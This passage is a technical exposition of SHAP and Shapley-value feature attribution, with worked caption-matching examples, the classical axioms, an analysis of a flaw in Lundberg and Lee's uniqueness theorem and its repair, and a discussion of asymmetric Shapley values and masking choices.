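# SHAP and the properties that let Shapley values serve as scores

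## How a model's prediction is divided among its inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine learning model by dividing the model's output among the parts of the input. Each part, such as a word of a sentence, a patch of an image or a column of a table, receives a number called its attribution, which measures how far it raised or lowered the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named the method, but the rule for dividing the output is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in *A value for n-person games* (1953) for sharing the gains of people who cooperate.

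Researchers have since used these attributions to compute scores, such as the share of a prediction that comes from text rather than images. They usually justify these scores by citing the properties of the Shapley value. But a score computed from the attributions does not necessarily have the same properties, and judging whether it does requires some familiarity with the cooperative game used to compute the Shapley values.

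### From gloves to predictions

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a rule that assigns a number to every subset of them. A subset is called a coalition, and its number is what its members could obtain together without the other players. Game theorists call the rule the characteristic function. In machine learning it is usually called the value function and written $v$, so $v(S)$ is the worth of coalition $S$.

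Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, used a market for gloves as one of his examples. Suppose two players each own a right glove and a third owns a left one. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove sells for nothing. Together the three players can earn one dollar, and the problem is how to split it.

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the coalition's worth with the player minus its worth without, so it depends on who else is in the coalition. The owner of the left glove adds a dollar to any coalition that already has a right glove, and nothing to an empty one. Shapley's solution was to let the players join in a random order, with every order equally likely, and to pay each player the average of what he adds on joining. The left glove's owner adds a dollar unless he comes first, which happens a third of the time, so he gets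 two thirds of a dollar. The two owners of right gloves get a sixth of a dollar each.

A prediction can be treated as a game whose players are parts of the input and whose value $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are present. Computing $v(S)$ requires a rule for hiding, or masking, the absent parts. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) replaces each absent word with a mask token and sets the pixels of absent image patches to zero. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) instead averages the model's output over all the values that the absent features could take. Different masking rules can produce different games from the same model, and so different Shapley values.

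The analyst also chooses which output to divide. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) mentions correctness, confidence and entropy as candidates. The method needs one number per coalition.

Many explanation methods can be described using a cooperative game, and the Shapley value is one way of summarizing that game. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) covers 26 existing methods that all work by removing parts of the input, and traces each of them to a function on subsets that can be read as such a game.

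The classical theory sets the worth of the empty coalition to zero, but a model usually returns some output even when the whole input is missing. This output is the base value, and the attributions together account for the difference between it and the prediction. Subtracting the base value from every output gives the empty coalition a worth of zero without changing any marginal contribution, because a marginal contribution is a difference between two outputs.

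### A worked example

Take an invented model that rates how well a caption matches an image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The caption has two words, T1 and T2, and the image is a single patch, I. T1 might be a noun that names what the patch shows, and T2 an adjective that fits it badly. With three players there are eight coalitions, and the model returns these outputs:

| Present | none | T1 | T2 | I | T1+T2 | T1+I | T2+I | all |
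|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The base value is 0.2 and the full input gives 0.8, leaving 0.6 to divide among the inputs. The words have no effect without the image, and the image alone raises the prediction slightly. Most of the rise comes when T1 and the image are both present, and adding T2 to that pair lowers the prediction by 0.1.

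There are six orders in which the three players can arrive. Each row below gives what each player adds at the moment it joins.

| Order | T1 | T2 | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, T2, I | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| T1, I, T2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| T2, T1, I | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| T2, I, T1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| I, T1, T2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| I, T2, T1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4/15 | −1/30 | 11/30 |

Every row sums to 0.6 because the prediction goes from 0.2 to 0.8 in every order. The averages therefore also sum to 0.6 (8/30 − 1/30 + 11/30 = 18/30).

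In symbols, for $n$ players, this calculation is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players ahead of $i$ in the order $\pi$. The same number comes out of a sum over coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ is the size of the coalition. Counting the orders shows that the two forms agree. The players ahead of $i$ are exactly the members of $S$ in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the orders, because the members of $S$ can come in any order among themselves, and so can the players after $i$. The fraction is therefore the probability that the players ahead of $i$ in a random order are exactly the members of $S$.

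T1 can join the empty coalition, T2 alone, I alone, or T2 with I. The weights of these coalitions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and T1 adds 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.5 to them. The weighted sum is 0.1 + 1/6 = 4/15, as before. Three players form only eight coalitions, which are easy to go through by hand, but twenty players form more than a million, so practical methods approximate the Shapley values.

Leave-one-out is a shortcut that removes each part from the full input in turn and measures how the output changes, instead of going through every coalition. In the example, it gives 0.5 for T1, −0.1 for T2 and 0.6 for I. These scores add up to 1.0, but the output rose by only 0.6. The joint effect of T1 and the image disappears when either is removed, so leave-one-out counts it in full for both.

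Masking one input at a time can also make important inputs look irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the expression "1 OR 1". If either input is masked, the answer is still 1, so the shortcut wrongly treats both as irrelevant. Considering every subset of inputs fixes this. When both inputs are unknown, the chance of a 1 is 3/4. Knowing that either input is 1 raises the chance to 1, and this increase of 1/4 is split equally, so each input gets 1/8.

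Their 2010 paper is one of several that brought Shapley's idea into machine learning before SHAP. In *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) had used it to work out which elements of a neural network are responsible for a given function, based on the effects of many perturbations. Others adapted their method to choose features for a model. Lundberg and Lee count three earlier approaches that explain predictions with the classic Shapley equations. Shapley regression values require retraining the model on every subset of features. Shapley sampling values avoid the need for retraining by filling in absent features from training data. Quantitative Input Influence, a broader framework, includes a nearly identical sampling scheme that was developed independently. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting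 model predictions* (2016), the immediate predecessor of the SHAP paper, still used the name "expectation Shapley values".

### Shapley's axioms

Averaging over orders sounds reasonable, but so might other recipes. The case for this one rests on a theorem. Shapley wrote down a few conditions that any division ought to meet and proved that only one division meets them all. In the form now usual there are four:

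1. *Efficiency*: $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. The readings account for the entire change in the output, with nothing left over and nothing counted twice.
2. *Symmetry*: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i=\phi_j$. Parts with the same effect get the same reading, even if one is a word and the other a patch of pixels.
3. *Null player*: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i=0$. A part that never moves the output reads zero.
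4. *Additivity*: $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$ for any two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players. Measuring two outputs separately and adding the readings gives the same result as measuring their sum.

Shapley counted three axioms. In the version Sobolev gives in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the efficiency axiom also covers players who contribute nothing. Later authors split that axiom in two, which makes four. Lundberg and Lee's framework reaches the same formula from a different set of properties (local accuracy, missingness and consistency). The four classical axioms remain the standard justification. *TopoSHAP* (2026), for example, gives them as the reason that explainable machine learning adopted Shapley values.

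These four mild conditions are enough to leave only one answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the core of the argument. In a game where a group of players earns a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise, outsiders are null players and get zero. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency force an equal split. Every other game is a sum of such games, some possibly with negative amounts, so additivity determines its answer too.

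In the example, the prediction minus the base value is the sum of 0.1 for the image alone, 0.6 for T1 and the image together, and −0.1 for all three inputs together. T1 and the image each get half of the 0.6, and the three inputs share the −0.1 equally. T1 therefore gets 0.3 − 1/30, the image gets 0.1 + 0.3 − 1/30, and T2 gets −1/30, which are the values in the table.

The breakdown also shows, as the averages do not, that T2 receives only a third of the loss, even though adding T2 is what spoils the match. T1 and the image receive the rest. Under the axioms, the loss is a joint product of the three inputs because it occurs only when all three are present. Someone who thinks T2, the badly fitting adjective, deserves all the blame disagrees with the axioms, and a more careful calculation would not resolve that disagreement.

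How much weight each axiom deserves is debatable. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, considers additivity the least normative axiom, more a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness. He also finds "efficiency" a loose name because it suggests that everyone working together is the best arrangement, which is not true in some games. The example is such a game, because the model's output is higher without T2 than with it. In machine learning, "efficiency" means only that the scores add up to the total being divided.

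Efficiency is needed, however, to single out the Shapley value. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky list null player, symmetry and additivity as the criteria that the Shapley value uniquely satisfies, and mention efficiency afterwards as a further merit. But the Banzhaf value, another averaging rule from game theory, also satisfies those three. It gives equal weight to every coalition, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order. In the example, the Banzhaf values are 0.275, −0.025 and 0.375, which sum to 0.625 instead of the total that efficiency requires.

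### What a score needs from its ingredients

A score is a number computed from attributions, nearly always by adding some of them, dividing by others, or averaging over many inputs. This arithmetic makes sense only if the attributions share a unit, have a meaningful zero, can be added, and can be compared across parts, inputs and models. The axioms address each of these requirements, some more fully than others.

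Shapley stated that describing a coalition by a single number presupposes players who measure utility on the same scale and can transfer it freely among themselves. This is a strong assumption about people, but it is easy to meet for a model, because there is one output and every marginal contribution is a difference between two values of it. The efficiency axiom then fixes the attributions to that output's scale, so a method that multiplied them all by ten would violate the axiom.

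SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, so their sizes can be compared directly across models only when the outputs share a scale. Parcalabescu and Frank compare several models that match images with captions. CLIP returns an absolute score (30.3 for one caption), while ALBEF and LXMERT return probabilities. An attribution of 0.2 is therefore tiny for CLIP but large for ALBEF and LXMERT.

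The null player axiom makes a zero score meaningful by guaranteeing that a part with no effect in any coalition gets zero. The converse doesn't hold, because a part's effects can cancel. For example, a word's Shapley value would be exactly zero if it raised the output by 0.1 when it arrived first, lowered it by 0.1 when it arrived last, and did nothing in between. A zero also presupposes a way of hiding parts, since "no effect" means that masking the part doesn't change the output.

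Two easily confused axioms, efficiency and additivity, govern how attributions add up. Efficiency ensures that the attributions within one prediction sum to the full amount being divided. The two words together receive 4/15 − 1/30 = 7/30 and the image receives 11/30, for a total of 0.6. Additivity applies across predictions or models. The attributions for the average of two models' outputs are the averages of the attributions for each, provided that both games have the same players.

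Neither axiom makes 7/30 the only possible value for the text's contribution. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest treating a group of tokens as a single player, present or absent as a block, when the group is of interest. Here the two players would be the text and the image. The text adds nothing when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4, and the image gets 7/20. These values also sum to 0.6 and satisfy every axiom. The text's 1/4 differs slightly from 7/30 because a group's Shapley value and the sum of its members' Shapley values are different quantities.

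*Comparability.* Within a single prediction, symmetry makes attributions comparable in a minimal sense: parts that contribute equally receive equal attributions, whatever kind of part they are. For comparisons across inputs and models, Štrumbelj and Kononenko rely on efficiency. They argue that the contributions are "implicitly normalized" because they always sum to the difference between the prediction and its base value. That helps, but the difference varies from one prediction to the next. T1's attribution of 4/15 is under half of the 0.6 difference in the example, but it would be nearly all of a difference of 0.3. The two attributions would be equal as amounts but not as shares, and none of the four axioms specifies which to compare.

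Attention weights and gradients are common alternatives to Shapley values that take less compute, but neither automatically has these properties. Attention weights determine how strongly each token draws on every other inside a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that these weights cannot be Shapley values of any game unless all tokens receive equal attention. Roughly, the weights with which a token attends to the others always sum to one, so its presence adds exactly one to the total, and its Shapley value would have to be one however much attention it received. Parcalabescu and Frank add that the weights are spread over many layers and heads with no agreed way of combining them, and that the attention-based relevance method they examined produces no negative values, so it could not identify a part like T2 as harmful.

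Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of a network of pipes and computes the maximum flow through it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that this yields Shapley values for tokens in the same layer. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, replied that the maximum flow is often not unique, which undermines the result, and proposed a modified problem with a single solution. Even with that repair, the total being divided is the flow through the network, not the model's prediction.

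A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. It is measured in output per unit of input, so the gradients for a pixel and for a person's age have no common scale. Gradients also need not sum to the output. Sarpong and Commey compare attribution methods using the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). The gradient there is 1 for each input, or 2 in total, but the output is only 1 higher than at (0, 0). With (0, 0) as the reference, the Shapley value of each input is 1/2.

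## Lundberg and Lee's framework and its uniqueness theorem

By 2017 researchers had several ways of attributing a prediction to its inputs, only some of which came from game theory. Lundberg and Lee argued that six of these methods produce explanations of the same form, and that among explanations of that form only the Shapley values have three desirable properties. Their theorem is false as printed, because other rules also have the three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample and proves a repaired version that adds symmetry, one of the classical axioms.

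### The explanation model

Lundberg and Lee start from the observation that a simple model is its own best explanation. A deep network is too complicated for that, so they explain it with a second, simpler model, which they call the explanation model and write $g$. Its input is a list $z'$ of $M$ zeros and ones, one for each part of the original input, where 1 means that the part is present and 0 that it is absent. The explanation model is a sum:

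$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i.$$

An explanation starts at $\phi_0$ and adds $\phi_i$ for each part $i$ that is present. Lundberg and Lee call any method whose explanations have this form an additive feature attribution method.

A map $h_x$ turns these lists, the simplified inputs, into inputs that the original model $f$ can take. If $x$ is the input to explain and $x'$ is its simplified version, then $h_x(x')=x$. For other lists, $h_x$ produces a version of $x$ with some parts masked. Van Batenburg's illustration divides an image into four squares. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) gives the whole image, and (0, 1, 1, 0) gives the image with the first and last squares blacked out. The output for a list $z'$ is $f_x(z')=f(h_x(z'))$. This is the value function from the previous section in different notation, so $f_x(S)$ below means the output when only the parts in $S$ are present.

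For the caption example, the explanation model built from the Shapley values is

$$g(z')=0.2+\tfrac{4}{15}z'_{T1}-\tfrac{1}{30}z'_{T2}+\tfrac{11}{30}z'_{I}.$$

The sum gives 0.8 when every part is present and 0.2 when none is, and both match the model. For the image alone it gives 0.57, but the model returns 0.3. For the two words without the image it gives 0.43, but the model returns 0.2. The sum has no term for the joint effect of T1 and the image, so it divides that effect between them and counts each one's share even when the other is absent. The attributions account for a single prediction, and they can be a poor guide to what the model would return if someone deleted a part.

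LIME, the best known of the six methods, fits $g$ by regression. It masks random parts of the input, records the model's outputs, and finds the coefficients that best reproduce them, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the original. For text, its $h_x$ sets the count of an absent word to zero. For images, it replaces an absent group of pixels with the average of its neighbours.

DeepLIFT works backwards through a neural network to divide the difference between the output for $x$ and the output for a reference input among the inputs. The user picks a reference value for each input, meant to be typical and uninformative. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* had already treated both as approximations to Shapley values that differ mainly in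 their reference input. The other three members of the class are Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence, the Shapley-based methods from the previous section.

Belonging to this class is a weak condition. Any list of $M+1$ numbers defines some $g$, so the definition excludes only explanations that need more than one number per part, such as those with a separate term for each pair. The properties are therefore needed to single out the Shapley values.

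### Three properties

Lundberg and Lee ask for the following:

1. *Local accuracy*: $f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i x'_i$. The explanation model matches the original model at the input being explained.
2. *Missingness*: if $x'_i=0$, then $\phi_i=0$. A part that the input lacks gets nothing.
3. *Consistency*: take any two models $f$ and $f'$. Let $\Delta_i(S)=f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)$ be the marginal contribution of part $i$ to coalition $S$ under $f$, and let $\Delta'_i(S)$ be its marginal contribution under $f'$. If $\Delta'_i(S)\ge\Delta_i(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(f',x)\ge\phi_i(f,x)$. If a part's marginal contributions are at least as large in the new model, its attribution is at least as large too.

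Van Batenburg's statement of local accuracy also sets $\phi_0$ equal to the base value $f_x(\emptyset)$. Without that condition, a rule could subtract a constant from $\phi_0$ and divide it equally among the parts.

The first two properties concern one explanation at a time, whereas consistency is a condition on the rule that produces explanations, so checking it requires comparing the rule's results for different models. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example of a method that fails it. Two decision trees predict the risk of a disease from fever and cough, and the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. Model A returns 80 for a person with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same, except that it adds 10 whenever the person has a cough.

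The Saabas method, an earlier way of explaining trees, follows a person's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. Model A splits on fever first. For a person with fever and a cough, the average goes from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so cough gets 40. Model B splits on cough first, and the average goes from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so cough gets 25. Cough matters more in Model B, yet its Saabas attribution is lower there. Its SHAP value rises from 30 in Model A to 35 in Model B.

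Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper states that only one explanation model has the additive form and all three properties, and its coefficients are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee concluded that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, because the six methods already respect missingness.

### Young's axioms, and what missingness means

The theorem rests on H. Peyton Young's proof, in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy is efficiency with the base value included, and their consistency is strong monotonicity. Young's version uses strong monotonicity in place of both the null-player axiom and additivity, which appeals to anyone who shares Serrano's doubts about additivity.

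Unlike Young's, Lundberg and Lee's list of properties leaves out symmetry and includes missingness. Missingness has no counterpart in Young's theorem because every player in a cooperative game is present from the start.

Missingness differs from the null-player axiom, though authors often treat them as the same property. Missingness concerns parts that were absent from the input before any masking. For example, a text classifier may have one feature for each word in a large vocabulary, and a word that does not occur in the document has $x'_i=0$. The null-player axiom concerns parts that are present but make no difference to the output. *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations*, a teaching text, combines the two as "Dummy (missingness)", a single property by which features with no marginal effect receive zero.

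In most applications every part is present, so $x'$ is a list of ones and every rule satisfies missingness trivially. Aaron Fisher's comment *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* drops the property for this reason. Fisher's main example also shows that a negative finding differs from a missing one. An analyst estimates the probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19 from three facts: no dry cough, a fever, and a positive nasal swab. The absence of a cough lowers the estimate from 0.10 to 0.05 if the analyst learns it first, and it receives a negative attribution.

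Shapley values satisfy both missingness and the null-player axiom, so confusing the two does not affect correctly computed values. But it can lead to wrong conclusions about what Lundberg and Lee's three properties imply, because the null-player axiom is not one of them and cannot be derived from them.

### A fixed order satisfies all three

Lundberg and Lee left out symmetry because they believed that consistency implied it. Van Batenburg's counterexample, from a bachelor thesis that Tim van Erven supervised at the University of Amsterdam, needs only two parts:

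| Present | none | 1 | 2 | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The parts are interchangeable. Each adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. Another rule might put part 2 first and part 1 second for every model, and credit each part with what it adds in that order. Under that rule, part 2 gets 1 and part 1 gets 2.

This rule meets every condition on Lundberg and Lee's list. The attributions sum to 3, as local accuracy requires. They would sum correctly for any model because the steps lead from the empty coalition to the full one. If the input lacks some parts, the rule gives those parts zero and orders the rest, so it satisfies missingness. Each part's attribution is a single marginal contribution, which for part 1 is $f_x(\{1,2\})-f_x(\{2\})$. If none of a part's marginal contributions falls when the model changes, its attribution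 does not fall either, so the rule is consistent. But the rule gives (2, 1), while the Shapley value gives (1.5, 1.5).

Others had found the same gap earlier. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the product of three inputs that are each almost always 0 but here all equal 1. Nearly all of the rise in the output comes when the last input is added, so a fixed order gives that input almost all the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each input a third. Fisher proves more generally that any weighted average over the orders has the three properties. In the two-part game, this allows every split between (1, 2) and (2, 1).

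There are other possibilities besides these averages, though Fisher left that question open. One is to add 1 to part 1's Shapley value and subtract 1 from part 2's for every model. The sum stays the same, and consistency still holds because the constants cancel when two models are compared. The result for the two-part game is (2.5, 0.5). For a model whose output never changes, the result is (1, −1), so two parts with no effect get nonzero attributions. This violates the null-player axiom, which every weighted average over orders satisfies.

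The error in the original proof comes from swapping the names of two parts. Lundberg and Lee tried to derive symmetry, which compares two parts under one model, from consistency, which compares one part's attribution under two models. They did this by exchanging parts $i$ and $j$, which works only if a rule's results don't depend on what the parts are called. The results of the fixed-order rule do depend on the names. Fisher identifies the hidden assumption as anonymity, a condition stronger than symmetry, so the proof assumed more than it set out to establish.

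Lundberg and colleagues repeated the uniqueness claim in 2018 and attributed the inconsistency of the Saabas method to its use of a single ordering. But a single ordering is consistent if it is the same for every model. If fever always comes first, cough gets 40 in Model A and 45 in Model B, so its attribution rises, as consistency requires. The Saabas attribution for cough falls because the method takes its ordering from the tree, and the two trees order the features differently.

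They also argued that attributions for different features are comparable only if the method is consistent. Consistency may be necessary, but it is not enough, because the fixed-order rule is consistent and still gives one of two identical parts twice as much as the other.

Losing symmetry would be a serious problem for scores. In the caption example, suppose a researcher reports the text's share of the 0.6 rise. If the words come first and the image last, the text's share is zero. If the image comes first, T1 gets 0.6 and T2 gets −0.1, so the text's share is five sixths. The Shapley values give a share of 7/18. The other two rules also satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency, so only symmetry excludes them.

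### The printed formula

The formula in Theorem 1 has a separate fault. Lundberg and Lee printed it as

$$\phi_i(f,x)=\sum_{z'\subseteq x'}\frac{|z'|!\,(M-|z'|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f_x(z')-f_x(z'\setminus i)\big],$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of parts present in $z'$, and $z'\setminus i$ is $z'$ with part $i$ set to zero. These weights would be right if $|z'|$ counted only the parts that arrive before $i$, but here it counts $i$ as well. When the input has all its parts, the sum includes the full coalition, for which the formula calls for the factorial of −1. That is undefined.

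Van Batenburg avoids the undefined term by testing the formula on an input that has parts 1 and 2 but lacks part 3. The model's output is 0 when no parts are present, 2 when only parts 1 and 2 are present, and 1 for every other coalition. Part 1 raises the output by 1 when it joins the empty coalition and by 1 when it joins part 2. The printed formula weights these contributions by 1/6 and 1/3, so part 1 gets 1/2. Part 2 gets the same, and part 3 gets zero. The attributions sum to 1, although the output rose by 2.

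Correcting the count of parts doesn't fully fix the formula. With $M=3$, the weights become 1/3 and 1/6, and part 1 still gets 1/2. The formula must also replace $M$ with the number of parts that the input has, which is 2. Both weights are then 1/2, parts 1 and 2 get 1 each, and the total is right. When nothing is missing, $M$ equals the number of parts in the input, so only the counting error remains. According to Fisher, the authors' errata list a typo in this equation, and the 2018 paper has the standard formula.

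### The repaired theorem

Simply adding symmetry to the list creates a conflict with missingness. Suppose a model has two possible parts and returns 0 with neither, 1 with either one and 2 with both. The input to explain contains only part 1. Missingness requires part 2's score to be zero. The parts contribute equally to every coalition, so symmetry requires part 1's score to be zero as well. But the output for this input is 1 and the base value is 0, so local accuracy fails.

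Van Batenburg resolves the conflict by restricting symmetry and consistency to the parts that the input contains. Call this set $A$. Restricted symmetry applies only to two parts in $A$, and only coalitions within $A$ count in deciding whether they contribute equally. Restricted consistency likewise compares marginal contributions only within $A$. The repaired theorem states that exactly one rule satisfies local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. It gives zero to the parts outside $A$, and to each part $i$ in $A$ it gives

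$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq A,\; i\in S}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(|A|-|S|)!}{|A|!}\,\big[f_x(S)-f_x(S\setminus\{i\})\big].$$

Checking that this formula has the four properties is routine. To show that no other rule has them, van Batenburg turns the model into a game on the parts in $A$ by subtracting the base value: $v(S)=f_x(S)-f_x(\emptyset)$. If two models produce the same game, every part has the same marginal contributions in both. Consistency, applied in both directions, then makes the attributions equal, so a rule with these properties can depend on the model only through the game. Each remaining property matches one of Young's, and Young's theorem completes the proof. The argument also requires $h_x$ to give a different input for each coalition, so that every possible game comes from some model.

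Young's theorem can be proved by induction, as the caption example can illustrate. As the previous section showed, the game is a sum of three terms: 0.1 when the image is present, 0.6 when T1 and the image are both present, and −0.1 when all three parts are. T2 appears only in the last term. Deleting the first two terms doesn't change T2's marginal contributions, so by consistency its attribution stays the same. In the remaining game, the three parts are interchangeable and must share −0.1 equally, so T2 gets −1/30.

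T1 appears only in the last two terms, so deleting the first doesn't change its score. In the resulting game, T2 still gets −1/30, for the same reason as before. T1 and the image are now interchangeable, so they split the rest of the 0.5 total equally and get 4/15 each. T1 therefore gets 4/15 in the full game as well. The image appears in every term, so we can't delete any of them to find its score, but by efficiency it gets the remainder, which is 0.6 − 4/15 + 1/30 = 11/30.

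The simpler games in this argument belong to models that nobody has trained. An analyst cannot tell from one explanation of one model whether the rule that produced it is consistent. Any numbers with the right sum satisfy local accuracy, and the theorem singles out the Shapley values only as part of a rule that covers all models.

### Giving up symmetry on purpose

It is not obvious that every explanation should satisfy the symmetry axiom. Fisher points out that the axiom is easier to justify in game theory, where the cost of recruiting each player can be subtracted from the team's earnings, after which the order of recruitment is arbitrary. The cost of measuring a model's input is in money, but the model's output may be a probability, in which case the cost can't be subtracted from it. The order in which inputs are measured also often reflects their cost, so it isn't arbitrary.

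In the COVID-19 example, clinics rarely take a swab before asking about fever and cough. The analyst's estimate is 0.10 with no information, 0.20 given only the fever, and 0.96 given only the positive swab. The fever adds little once the swab result is known. Its score is about 0.07 when averaged over all six orders. If the swab always comes last, the fever's score is 0.10, which is closer to what the fever check contributes in practice.

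Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, build a method on this freedom. The user chooses a probability $w(\pi)$ for each order $\pi$, and each part gets

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is again the set of parts ahead of $i$. Equal probabilities give back the ordinary Shapley value. Every other choice still satisfies efficiency, the null-player axiom and additivity. Frye and colleagues describe these rules as the only ones that do, which is true provided that no order may have a negative weight.

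Frye and colleagues want unequal weights so that credit can reflect causation. If one feature completely determines another and the two carry the same information, symmetry splits the credit equally, but someone who knows which is the cause may prefer to give it all the credit. They therefore put all the weight on orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for whatever it reveals about its effects, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds. Putting effects first instead measures what a cause contributes once its effects are known.

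They tried the method on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race ahead of the other eight features, and masked features in a way that respects correlations in the data. Averaged over the dataset, the attributions divide up the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, worth about 3% of accuracy. This is because sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn help predict income.

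Both results come from the same network and value function, and each adds up to the same total. Which one to report depends on whether sex should get credit for information that also reaches the model through occupation. The asymmetric result also depends on the user's causal assumptions being right, whereas the symmetric one needs none. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, supports asymmetric Shapley values using a full or partial causal ordering that the user specifies.

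### Do people divide credit this way?

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgement. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, described simple models to them, and asked them to divide the output among the inputs. They assumed that a good explanation should agree with those given by people who understand the model.

In one task, with 30 participants, a sickness score was 5 for a person with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a person with both, and 0 for a person with neither. Participants divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. Each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so SHAP gives each the average, 1. In the other task, with 52 participants, three men answered questions and together earned a dollar for each question that the best of them got right. They got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned 5 dollars. SHAP gives them 3, 2 and 0 dollars.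 This splits the first four dollars equally between the two men who could each have earned them, and gives the fifth to the man who earned it alone.

The most common human answer matched SHAP in both tasks, and Lundberg and Lee found much weaker agreement with LIME and DeepLIFT. In a follow-up, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the tree for Model A and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which again matched SHAP. Some participants gave more to fever, and fewer gave more to cough.

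This is modest evidence for the Shapley value. In both symptom tasks the two inputs are interchangeable, so any symmetric and efficient rule gives the equal split. They therefore can't distinguish the Shapley value from a rule that always divides the total equally. The profit task can, because an equal division would give the third man a share. In none of the tasks did participants have a reason, such as a known causal order, to treat one input differently from another.

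In a review published by NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that Lundberg and Lee had chosen the cases to favour SHAP. The reviewer suggested that people's intuitions might differ from SHAP's values for a neuron that responds to a pattern and outputs zero when the match is too weak. When the output is zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, while SHAP could give positive values to the pixels that fit the pattern and negative values to the others.

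A small version of this neuron has two inputs. One adds 2, the other subtracts 2, and the neuron outputs the sum minus 1, or zero if that is negative. It outputs 1 when only the first input is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, the SHAP values are 1/2 and −1/2. They correctly reflect that the second input cancels the first, but they may surprise someone who sees that the neuron output 0. The reviewer later wrote that the authors had addressed the concerns.

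### One rule for each value function

The participants in these studies knew from the story what every combination of inputs would produce. With a neural network, the analyst has to decide what the output is when half the words are absent, and the theorem doesn't help with that decision. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that the axiomatic argument for SHAP doesn't cover this choice of value function. Sarpong and Commey describe it as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

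With symmetry restored to the required properties, the theorem guarantees that exactly one attribution rule satisfies them for a given choice of parts, output and masking method. Two analysts who mask the same input differently each get a unique set of Shapley values, but the most important part may differ between the sets, and the properties give no basis for choosing one set over the other.

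## One model with several different Shapley values

Suppose a model takes two features and ignores the second, so that $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model returns 1 for the input (1, 1) and 1/2 on average, so the Shapley values must divide a rise of 1/2 between the two features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to compare two ways of hiding a feature.

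The first way averages the model's output over the data points that agree with the features still present. If only the second feature is present and equals 1, the first feature must also equal 1, so the output is 1. The second way draws the hidden feature from the data without regard to the other one, so the second feature provides no information about the first and the output averages 1/2.

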